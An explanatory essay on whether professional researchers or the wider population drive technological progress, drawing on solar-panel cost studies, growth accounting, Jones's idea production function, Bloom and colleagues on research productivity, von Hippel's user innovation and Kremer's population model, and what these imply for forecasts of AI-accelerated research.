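# Do Professional Researchers or the Wider Population Drive Technological Progress, and What Follows for Forecasts?

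## What the question asks

Technological progress happens when people learn to make something new, or to make an existing product with less labour, material and equipment. Some of it comes from professional researchers in company laboratories, universities and government institutes. Some also comes from production engineers, machine operators, managers, customers and hobbyists, who mostly improve things while trying to get something else done. Economists disagree about how much each group contributes, and the answer affects forecasts of what would happen if research became much faster.

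Solar panels show why the question is hard to settle. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the cost of a typical silicon panel at $29.07 per watt in 1980 and $1.08 per watt in 2012, both in 2015 dollars. Over that period, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%. Manufacturers cut their silicon wafers from 500 micrometres thick to 180, raised the share of usable output from 75% to 95%, and went from plants that made 1 megawatt of panels a year to plants that made 1,000. Some people will credit this record to decades of laboratory work on better cells, and others to factories that learned to make a device that already worked in 1980 for a twenty-seventh of the cost.

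Kavlak and colleagues tried to calculate how much each cause contributed to the fall in the cost of a module. They first wrote an equation for the cost per watt of usable output, which adds together silicon, other materials, and the costs that depend on the size of the plant (labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation). From this they worked out how much of the fall came from each variable, and then they assigned each variable to a cause. They attributed the savings from higher efficiency, larger wafers and using less silicon to research and development (R&D), along with half of the saving on other materials. They attributed the savings from bigger plants to economies of scale, and those from fewer rejects to learning by doing, which is improvement that comes from production experience. On that assignment, R&D accounts for 59% of the fall in cost, scale for 22% and learning by doing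 for 7%.

R&D's apparent lead depends heavily on how Kavlak and colleagues assigned changes to causes, which is a matter of judgement. They counted a change as R&D if it needed a laboratory or some non-routine production activity, such as an experimental production line. They counted it as learning by doing only if it was incremental and came from repeated, routine manufacturing. They allow that learning by doing may also have helped with wafer size and silicon use. Assigning those two variables entirely to learning by doing, which goes further than their evidence does, would leave R&D and learning by doing with about a third each. The team also tried other assignments and judged its ranking of the causes robust, but the sizes of the shares are less robust.

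A later paper from an overlapping team classifies automation differently. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations that affected the cost of solar systems and counts automation as one kind. In the 2018 paper, automation that reduced wafer handling had been part of the case for crediting higher yields to learning by doing. The 2025 paper also places learning by doing entirely outside innovation, on the ground that getting better through repetition requires no new ideas. Anybody who thinks shop-floor improvement involves many new ideas will reject that definition and some of the paper's conclusions.

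### Researchers and everybody else

Formal research is work organised and paid for as R&D in a firm, university or government body. A professional researcher is someone whose paid job is formal research. The wider population is everyone else who may improve technology: production workers, engineers outside research departments, managers, users and hobbyists. The distinction depends on a person's job, not their education or talent, so an engineer with a doctorate who runs a production line belongs to the wider population.

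Governments need a sharper line than this for their statistics, and most take it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mainly rich countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", including work to devise new applications of what people already know. An activity has to meet five tests at once:

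- It aims at findings that are new, at least to the industry.
- It rests on original ideas and is not a routine change.
- Nobody can be sure at the start of the result, or of the time and money it will take.
- Somebody has planned it, budgeted for it and kept records.
- Other people could reproduce or use the result.

Basic research, applied research and experimental development can all count as R&D, but much of the work that improves technology does not. The OECD excludes copying and reverse engineering, routine changes to products and processes, tooling up, manufacturing start-up and market research. Its example of a hard case is a new fighter-bomber. Flight tests that integrate the aircraft with other systems for the first time are mostly R&D. Building a trial batch to see how the aircraft performs in service is not, but if a fault turns up that requires new experimental work, that work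 is R&D.

Knowledge that stays in one person's head fails the test of reproducibility. An airline mechanic may know things about an engine that its designers do not, but the OECD would count this knowledge as R&D only if somebody wrote it up as part of an R&D project, and every such project must involve a researcher. Official figures therefore attribute R&D to researchers partly by definition, and they do not measure how much improvement happens elsewhere.

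Lee and Walsh (2022), in *Non-R&D innovation*, reviewed studies of new products and methods that come from ordinary work outside organised R&D and concluded that they are more common than people think. Design can also fall outside R&D. At a workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Advancing Concepts and Models for Measuring Innovation* (2017), Bruce Tether of the University of Manchester presented survey results in which over 40% of American companies spent money on design outside R&D, slightly more than the share that spent money on R&D. His examples included Apple's iMac, whose novelty lay in its look and user interface rather than its underlying technology. Customers paid for that novelty, but whether it counts as technological progress is debatable.

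Professional research is also a fairly recent occupation. Ashish Arora of Duke University told the same workshop that the early American railroads, the most technically advanced businesses of their day, did little inventing themselves and relied on outsiders and the independent efforts of employees and contractors. T. D. Lockwood of the telephone company AT&T was convinced that employing professional inventors would never be profitable, though AT&T later became a leading research company. An estimate of professional researchers' share of progress in the age of steam may therefore not hold today.

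The United States has very roughly one and a half million researchers in a labour force of around 170 million, or about one worker in a hundred. These are round numbers, not an official count, and they depend on who is classed as a researcher. The OECD separates researchers from the technicians and support staff who work alongside them, and a count of everybody employed in R&D would be larger. At that ratio, if the average worker outside research contributed a hundredth as much to progress as the average researcher, the two groups would contribute about equally in total.

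### Invention, innovation and diffusion

An invention is a new device or method. An innovation is an invention that somebody has put to use or on sale. Cohen, Lee and Walsh (2021), in *How Innovative Are Innovations?*, trace the distinction to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. It matters here because the two steps often involve different people and separate spending. The paper cites an old estimate by Edwin Mansfield that R&D makes up only about half of the investment needed to bring an innovation to market. The rest goes on manufacturing, distribution and marketing. Diffusion is the later spread of an innovation to more users, firms and countries. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to cover invention, development and diffusion together, so anyone comparing numbers needs to check what each author means by the word.

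Two more terms describe how progress crosses between groups. User innovation is a product or method that people or firms develop because they expect to gain from using it, not from selling it. A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people other than those who paid for it. Solar power benefited from many spillovers. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers largely used wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they adopted the chip industry's methods for growing and slicing silicon crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most about 23% of the decline in solar costs from 1980 to 2012 came from outside the solar industry.

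### How economists measure progress

Economists usually infer technological progress from output, because nobody can count ideas in a way that reflects their value. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more equipment (capital deepening) or because the same labour and equipment produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, is meant to isolate the second kind of gain. Its growth is the usual measure of technological progress.

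Take a small economy that works 1,000 hours in a year and makes 10,000 solar panels. The next year it works the same hours with 6% more machinery and makes 10,500. Labour productivity has gone from 10 panels an hour to 10.5, a rise of 5%. To find out how much of this the extra machinery explains, economists weight the growth of capital by the share of income that goes to its owners. If that share is one third, then:

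growth in labour productivity = (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + growth in TFP

5% = (⅓ × 6%) + 3%

Capital deepening explains 2 percentage points and TFP gets the other 3. (The sum is an approximation that works well for small changes.)

The 3% is what remains after accounting for hours and machines. Bryan and Williams stress that TFP is a residual, though they also report that much of it does seem to reflect technology once economists adjust for the quality of labour and how intensively firms use their capital. TFP can overstate technology's contribution, because a bigger plant can raise it without any new idea. In the solar case, the growth of plants was the largest single source of savings after 2001. TFP can also understate technology's contribution, because some capital deepening results from invention. In the standard growth model of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, a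 society can get richer for a while by adding machines, but the gains peter out unless technology keeps improving. A country that keeps investing may be doing so because new technology keeps making it worthwhile, and the simple sum above doesn't count that as part of technology's contribution.

### Three questions that look like one

People who argue about who drives progress are often answering different questions. There are at least three:

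- The origin question: who comes up with new ideas?
- The accounting question: whose work accounts for the growth in productivity?
- The counterfactual question: what would happen to progress if researchers became better, faster or more numerous?

Answering one of the other questions does not answer the counterfactual question, because a discovery can be useless until manufacturers learn to make it. High-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors needed, are an example. Their discovery won a Nobel Prize, and people expected it to transform power transmission. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this had not happened, largely because nobody could manufacture the materials at commercial scale.

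Suppose a similar material succeeds. Researchers spend ten years finding it, factories spend the next twenty learning to make it cheaply, and it then goes into general use. The origin question is easy to answer, because the idea came from researchers. The accounting question has nearly the opposite answer, at least for someone who credits each gain to the people whose work immediately produced it, since the discovery added nothing to output until the factories had learned to make the material cheaply.

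Now suppose that the researchers had been twice as fast. If factories can learn only by practice, and that always takes twenty years, the material arrives in year twenty-five instead of year thirty. If the faster researchers could also have worked out in the laboratory half of what the factories learned by trial and error, it arrives in year fifteen. If the factories were busy with earlier discoveries and would not have started on this one any sooner, it still arrives in year thirty. Faster researchers therefore save five years, fifteen years or none, even though the actual history and the answers about origin and accounting are the same in all three cases.

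The shares themselves are also hard to define, because a product needs both the discovery and the factories, so each side can claim all of the credit. Any split that adds up to 100% needs a rule for dividing what the two sides did jointly. Kavlak and colleagues had to adopt one for solar panels because the variables in their cost equation multiply each other. The same gain in efficiency saves many dollars per watt when everything else about a panel is expensive, but only cents when everything else is cheap. Under their rule, which is sensible, R&D accounts for 59% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012. That does not mean that doubling the research effort would have raised the pace of improvement by 59%.

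The two sides also influence each other. Private solar research grew with the market for panels, which several governments had subsidised. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the cost decline, on the rough assumption that private firms did half of the effective R&D. More able researchers in 1980 might have achieved much less than their ability would suggest without a growing industry to sell to.

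Forecasters care mainly about the counterfactual question of what would happen to technology as a whole if something, such as artificial intelligence (AI) that can do research, multiplied the amount of research done in a year. The researcher speed-up, m, is the factor by which professional researchers' yearly output grows when they become more able, faster or more numerous. The research share, s, is the fraction of the current rate of technological progress that a forecaster attributes to these researchers. A forecaster who thinks s is close to 1 will tend to expect technology to speed up nearly as much as research does. One who thinks most progress comes from factories and users will expect much less from the same m, unless faster research also gives everybody else better things to work with. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how much AI will speed up research and still disagree widely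 about how much it will speed up technology as a whole.

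## The case that professional researchers drive progress

The argument for a research share close to 1 begins with the observation that any number of people can use an idea at once, while a computer serves only one worker at a time. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones making this point. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason. Paul Romer built a model of growth on this property in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

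Suppose a factory makes 10,000 solar panels a year from 1,000 hours of work. Adding a second factory with the same staff and machinery doubles output, but it also doubles the hours and machines, so each hour still yields 10 panels. Now suppose one engineer finds a way of slicing silicon that raises output by 10%. Both factories can use the method, and one factory's use doesn't reduce the other's gain. The discovery adds 2,000 panels a year across two factories, and the same discovery would add 100,000 across a hundred with no extra research.

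Output per worker therefore depends on the total stock of good ideas, however few people found them. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) counted the scientists and engineers doing R&D in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that they made up less than 1% of the workforce. On this view, such a small group can drive progress because the rest of the workforce can use each discovery.

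Romer's argument does not require the discoverers to be professionals. Michael Kremer's population model starts from the same property of ideas and treats everybody as a potential inventor. The case for professional researchers also requires that people who look for ideas for a living find most of the important ones. Jones and his co-authors mostly build that assumption into their equations.

### From researchers to growth

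The central equation is the idea production function, which gives the rate of progress from the effort that goes into finding ideas and the stock of ideas already found. In Jones's version:

growth of technology = constant × (researchers)^λ × (technology)^(−β)

The constant sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more new ideas, because some of them pursue the same discoveries.

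The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to sustain a given growth rate as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve technology by, say, 2% a year forever. If β is 1, the same researchers add a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, even the yearly amount shrinks. If β is between 0 and 1, old ideas help researchers find new ones, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant.

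Romer's original model amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 0, so that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones pointed out that this doesn't fit the historical record, because American income per person grew at about 1.8% a year for 125 years, with no lasting acceleration, while research expanded enormously. He concluded that β must be above 0.

That conclusion leads to a simple formula for long-run growth. Suppose technology grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well. The researchers' term grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the technology term shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. The two have to cancel out:

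λ × growth of researchers = β × growth of technology

Dividing by β gives:

long-run growth of technology = λ × growth of researchers / β

In Jones's data for 1950 to 1993, the number of researchers in his five countries grew by 4.83% a year and his measure of American technology grew by 1.46%, so λ/β is about 0.30. If research stopped taking a larger share of the workforce, the number of researchers would grow only as fast as the workforce did, at 1.2% a year. Long-run technological growth would then be 0.30 × 1.2%, or 0.36% a year. At that rate, technology would take about 190 years to double, compared with less than 50 at the old rate.

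On this theory, progress stays fast only if research effort keeps growing fast. A single increase in research speeds it up only temporarily. With the same values, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises the growth rate of technology by about half at first, but the gain fades because the extra progress makes further progress harder. Technology ends up about 23% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and grows no faster than before the doubling.

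### Jones's account of American growth

Jones used the theory to divide up the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 1993, which averaged 2% a year. He attributes more of the growth to technology than the standard sum does. Because new technology prompts some investment, he credits capital only when it grows faster than output. In the solar economy described earlier, machinery grew 1 point faster than output, so he would attribute half a point of growth to capital and 4.5 points to technology, instead of the standard sum's 2 and 3.

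| Source of growth, 1950–1993 | Points per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per unit of output | 0.09 | 4% |
| Workers moving from production into research | −0.01 | −1% |
| More education | 0.63 | 32% |
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 | 49% |
| A larger workforce to draw researchers from | 0.32 | 16% |

The education figure comes from outside the model. Average schooling among American adults rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5, and studies of wages suggest that each extra year makes a worker about 7% more productive. The two research rows cover all five countries because American firms can use ideas from anywhere. Together, these two rows account for 65% of growth.

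Jones was mainly interested in how much of this could last. People cannot spend ever more of their lives at school, and the share of workers in research must eventually level off. Growth had looked steady only because both kept rising. He expected it to decline gradually towards about 0.3% a year once they stopped rising.

The 65% is much weaker evidence about who produces ideas. Jones measured everything else in the table and then chose the value of λ/β that made the growth of research account for exactly what was left. He did not trace any improvement to a researcher, so if factory managers had produced a large part of American progress, their contribution would have ended up in the research rows.

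He tested what would happen if a quarter of growth came from something outside the model, and found that education and the rising share of researchers would still explain at least 60%. About half of that is education, though. His method would have put the missing quarter in the two research rows, and taking it out cuts them from 65% of growth to about 40%.

A better check uses estimates of R&D's return to society as a whole, including spillovers. Jones cites estimates of 20% to 50% a year. American R&D spending was 2% to 2.5% of national income, which implies that research added between 0.4 and 1.25 percentage points to yearly growth, or 0.6 to 1.87 points in the units of his table. His own figure of 1.29 falls inside that range, though he acknowledges that it is at the upper end of existing estimates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated only about 0.2 points before any conversion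 of units. Jones attributes the difference mainly to two choices. Many such studies leave out federally funded research, and the BLS assumed that past R&D loses almost 9% of its value each year. The check therefore depends on the return to R&D and how long its benefits last, both of which are uncertain.

Jones also thinks the official definition of a researcher is too narrow. It emphasises work that needs the equivalent of a four-year degree, so it probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Research has also become more formal, and some of the measured growth in researchers may only be people acquiring the job title. He used the official count because there was no other. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) ties long-run growth to the number of people in the world who are "searching for ideas", a group that could easily include engineers and hobbyists. Some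 of the disagreement about who drives progress is about whether to call engineers and hobbyists researchers.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known work in this tradition, measures how hard it has become to keep technology growing. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed growth rate, but if it falls, sustaining that rate takes more researchers.

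They count "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD that borrows their title. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If it spends $80 million when they earn $80,000, it still has 1,000. Some of the money goes on equipment and materials, so the figure measures total research effort, and the industry employs fewer than 1,000 actual scientists.

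Their leading case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth of around 35% a year held for nearly half a century. To measure the research effort behind it, they collected the R&D spending of more than 35 multinational companies. They weighted a conglomerate's spending by the share of its patents that dealt with semiconductors, and in one version counted all the spending of specialists such as Intel (Bloom et al. 2019, online appendix). They found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by almost 7% a year.

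Much of the rapid decline in research productivity for chips reflects how quickly chips improved. In the appendix's robustness checks, research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in chip density, compared with about 2.5% for each 1% improvement in total factor productivity in the economy as a whole. The semiconductor industry used up its easier ideas quickly because it put so many people to work on them.

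The title of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" has caused some confusion. Clancy gives the example of American corn yields, which rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Some critics conclude that ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues disagree because they measure growth as a percentage, and 1.5 bushels was 1.5% of the yield in 1980 but only about 1% by 2008. They write in their 2017 working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

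Another objection is that progress comes largely from new kinds of technology. Breeding a faster horse gets harder and harder, but somebody invents the car. If that were the whole explanation, research productivity could fall in every established field without falling across the economy. The team therefore used American TFP, which in principle covers new products as well as old ones. They compared its growth in each decade since the 1930s with investment in "intellectual property products", a category that is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films.

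Research effort in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep total factor productivity (TFP) growing at the same pace. Most of the fall in research productivity reflects the growth in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. Counting American researchers directly gives very similar growth in effort.

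There is some firm-level evidence against this. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, which uses US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, finds that R&D has become more productive for the firms that pay for it, but also that rivals now displace a firm's innovations more often. If more of what a firm gains from research comes at a competitor's expense, returns to individual firms can rise while the economy gets less progress out of each researcher.

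### The assumption that research produces all TFP growth

In their economy-wide calculation, Bloom and colleagues divide all TFP growth by research effort. The BLS estimates how much R&D and similar investments contribute to growth and removes that amount from its official TFP series. Bloom and colleagues add it back, "in accordance with the model". They therefore credit research with both the contribution the BLS measured and all the growth it could not explain.

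*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calls this an unsupported assumption. It argues that better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge also raise TFP. Clancy adds causes that have little to do with technology. He cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less.

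Recent manufacturing figures cast doubt on the assumption that research accounts for all TFP growth. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, report that TFP growth in American manufacturing fell to near zero between 2010 and 2022, among leading firms as well as those behind them. American manufacturers kept doing research in those years, so the assumption implies that their research suddenly achieved almost nothing. It seems more likely that some research succeeded while other things held TFP back, in which case TFP growth is a poor measure of what research produced.

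Bloom and colleagues themselves ask how much of TFP growth comes from innovation and how much from moving workers and capital to better uses. They say that reasonable adjustments would not change their basic point. This is right for their purposes, because if research had produced half of TFP growth in every decade, research productivity would be half as high throughout but would still have fallen 41-fold.

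The share of TFP growth that comes from research would have had to change enormously to overturn their result. Research effort in the 1930s was one twenty-third of its later level, so if research productivity had been constant, research would have produced at most one twenty-third as much growth. Total TFP growth was higher in the 1930s, so research would have accounted for no more than about 2.4% of it, even if it accounted for all growth after 2000. That is hard to believe, because large industrial laboratories already existed in the 1930s. A smaller change is quite possible, but if the research share doubled from 40% to 80%, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

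The same reply does not show that the research share is close to 1, because the calculation gives the same result whether the share is 30% or 100%, as long as it is stable. The case studies avoid some of this problem, because crop yields and chip density are closer than TFP to what researchers were trying to improve. But the team still divided the whole improvement by research effort, so a production engineer outside the R&D budget who helped make transistors smaller would raise the measured productivity of researchers.

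The case depends more on a theoretical argument. Neither more machines nor more education can keep growth going indefinitely. That leaves new ideas, and R&D is the only search for ideas that governments have measured consistently for decades. It is reasonable to conclude that ideas drive long-run growth, but the claim that professional researchers supply nearly all of them needs a different kind of evidence.

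Jones himself leaves some room for other causes. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, he lists a decline in misallocation among the reasons American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years. Misallocation means that workers and capital are stuck where they produce less than they could elsewhere, so reducing it raises TFP even if nobody discovers anything new.

### From human researchers to AI

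In Jones's theory, growth depends on the number of researchers, and human researchers come from a population that may stop growing. AI systems that did the same work could multiply without more people being born or educated. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) expected growth to slow at some point, but mentioned a speculative exception in which AI might replace workers to some extent and lead to faster growth.

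Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated an idea production function that includes equipment as well as people. They used data on 151 models for two computer-vision tasks, all built with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Computing power mattered much more to this research than equipment does to ordinary science. If all American R&D came to resemble it, firms would invest more in computing for each scientist, the scientists would get more done, and the resulting growth would pay for still more computing. The paper estimates that productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. The model treats the R&D sector as the only source of new technology, so this estimate assumes a research share of 1.

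The heads of several AI companies also expect much of AI's benefit to come through science. Epoch AI collects three examples to argue against them. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and by Epoch AI's count three of them are research, in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in an interview that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". He also spoke of "radical abundance", but according to Epoch AI he named no route to it other than research. Sam Altman of OpenAI takes a more mixed position in "Three Observations". He compares AI to the transistor, which spread to every part of the economy, but still expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

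At least in Epoch AI's account, none of the three estimates how much of today's progress comes from researchers, and their expectations don't require that share to be large. AI might speed up research far more than other work, in which case science could become the main source of gains even if it contributes only a small share now. Some of the benefits they have in mind would also barely register in TFP. A cure for a common cancer would be worth a great deal to the people whose lives it extended, but most of that value wouldn't appear as extra output per hour.

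## The case that the wider population drives progress

Ideas can drive growth even if professional researchers find only a minority of them. People who believe this give three different reasons, which lead to different predictions. Suppose a country moves 10,000 experienced engineers from its factories into research laboratories:

- Small improvements: if most progress consists of small changes that people make in the course of other work, it may slow down, because the factories have lost the people who were improving them.
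- Numbers: if progress depends on how many people might have a good idea, little changes, because the same people are still having ideas.
- Exchange: if progress depends on how well people learn from one another, the result depends on whether the engineers stay in touch with the factories they left.

### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes part of the case for small improvements in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints the relevant passage. Hanson was arguing against a scenario in which one small team's AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world within days to months. People who expect this, he wrote, often assume that a few geniuses doing basic research produce most economic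 progress. He replied with three claims:

- Most economic progress does not come from basic research.
- Most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.
- Intelligence does not raise productivity vastly more in research than in other work.

These three claims could all be true even if the research share were close to 1. Basic research is only one part of formal research, and a chip maker's development engineers are professional researchers even if they never do basic research. The claim about geniuses concerns how achievement is spread among researchers, and a hundred thousand ordinary scientists could together produce all progress. The claim about intelligence affects the researcher speed-up, m, because it limits how much more research a cleverer researcher would do. Hanson cites no sources for these three claims in the passage. One reader complained that the sources he cites for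 other claims there are weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Hanson gave more of his reasons in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. In his example, the biggest jumps in the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 make up only a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small insights before they work. He thinks academic research is similar, because in every field the most cited papers collect a relatively small share of all citations. Citations are a rough guide at best, since researchers stop citing an idea once everybody knows it.

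A smooth record of improvement doesn't show who made the improvements. A railway's drivers and mechanics could have produced one, but so could professional researchers in a design office, working on one component after another. For a modern jet engine, equally smooth improvement might come almost entirely from R&D departments.

Edmund Phelps, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2006, argues in *Mass Flourishing* (2013) that the rapid growth that began in Britain and America in the nineteenth century came mainly from people in business. They noticed possible improvements in their own trades, tried them out, and called in scientists and engineers when they needed technical help. Drawing on Friedrich Hayek, Phelps says that much useful knowledge is local, such as what a foreman knows about one workshop, which no laboratory could collect. He also argues that science cannot explain why some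 countries began to grow rapidly and others did not, since scientific discoveries were available to all of them. He attributes the difference to values and institutions that encouraged ordinary people to experiment.

A country can grow quickly by using other people's inventions well, which weakens the comparison between countries. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because its skills and institutions let it use technology from abroad, even if Belgians invented little of it. Phelps also counts new business methods and consumer products as innovations. Some of these raise productivity, but others mostly win customers from competitors, so innovation in his sense could be widespread even if research accounts for a large share of technological progress.

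Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explains more precisely why people outside laboratories would innovate when specialists could do it for them. Developing a product takes information about what the user needs, which users usually have, and about how to make something that meets the need, which manufacturers usually have. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer in a usable form, and he argues that people tend to solve problems where the stickiest information already is.

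Suppose a bakery's dough jams its mixing machine on humid days. The bakers know which doughs jam it, how long that takes, and what the machine sounds like just before. The manufacturer has better engineers, but one of them would have to spend weeks in the bakery to learn this. If the visit costs $20,000 and a baker can learn enough to fit a new scraper for $2,000, the bakery will do the job itself. The manufacturer might still pay for the visit if thousands of bakeries had the same problem, so users have the biggest advantage with needs that are unusual or that nobody has noticed yet. Von Hippel therefore expects users to come up with products that do something new, and manufacturers to be better at making familiar products cheaper and more reliable.

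If von Hippel is right, making researchers much faster would hardly speed up some innovations, because even cleverer engineers at the manufacturer would still have to find out what happens in the bakery. That can be easier if the machine has sensors that send the manufacturer a record of every jam. Some of von Hippel's users are also professional researchers. Some of his earliest work was on scientific instruments, whose users are scientists. A physicist who builds a better microscope for her own experiments is both a user innovator and a professional researcher.

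### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's argument about the number of people does not depend on what kind of improvement they make. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however large the population is. Because everybody can use an invention once it exists, the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to the number of people:

growth of technology = g × population

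Here g is the research productivity of an average person. If 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, 200 million will improve it by 0.04%.

Nobody measured technology in 5000 BC, so Kremer used population as a proxy. Following Thomas Malthus, he assumed that for most of history better technology increased the population instead of making people richer. When a new crop or tool raised incomes, more children survived, and the population grew until land became crowded and incomes fell back to where they had started.

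The amount of land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Kremer suggests that land's share of output was at most about a third. With that value:

output = technology × population^(2/3)

Dividing by population gives income per person:

income per person = technology / population^(1/3)

For income per person to stay the same, population^(1/3) has to grow as fast as technology does. Population itself must then grow three times as fast:

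growth of population = 3 × growth of technology

Substituting the first equation into this one gives Kremer's prediction:

growth of population = 3g × population

A population twice as large should therefore grow at twice the rate, so in Kremer's model each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is faster than exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

He tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table applies that rule to some of his figures. The actual rate is the average growth rate from each date to the next in his series.

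| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth by the rule | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

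This is a good fit for such a simple theory. The large miss for the period starting in 1300 is due to the Black Death. By 1980 growth had begun to slow because richer people were having fewer children, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but this depends heavily on the twentieth-century data, and the figure falls to 62% when longer periods get more weight. But population growth began accelerating long before modern industry, rising from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% a year between then and 1600.

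The early population figures are educated guesses based on archaeology. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and he notes that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found. Later series add only limited confirmation because many of them reuse the same numbers. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), one well-known series of world output uses Kremer's population figures, and another relies heavily, for the years before 1500, on the atlas that Kremer used.

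Technology might also have accelerated for reasons unrelated to population, with each invention making the next one easier. Kremer calculated that, for this to match the population record, every doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up anything like eightfold. He concedes that the relationship could have been different in the past, but finds that less plausible than a theory in which invention depends on population.

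### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test avoids some of the problems with a single world total. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and left five regions with almost no contact: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and the small Flinders Island nearby. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most people, so it should have progressed fastest and been the most densely populated by 1492.

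| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with a wide range of tools, and Tasmanians had fewer tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions that still had people falling into this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance would be 1 in 120.

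Those odds assume that a large territory brings no other advantages. Jared Diamond later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which would put it first regardless of the effect of population. The densities don't match perfectly either. Tasmania's may have been higher than Australia's, which Kremer attributes to the amount of desert on the mainland.

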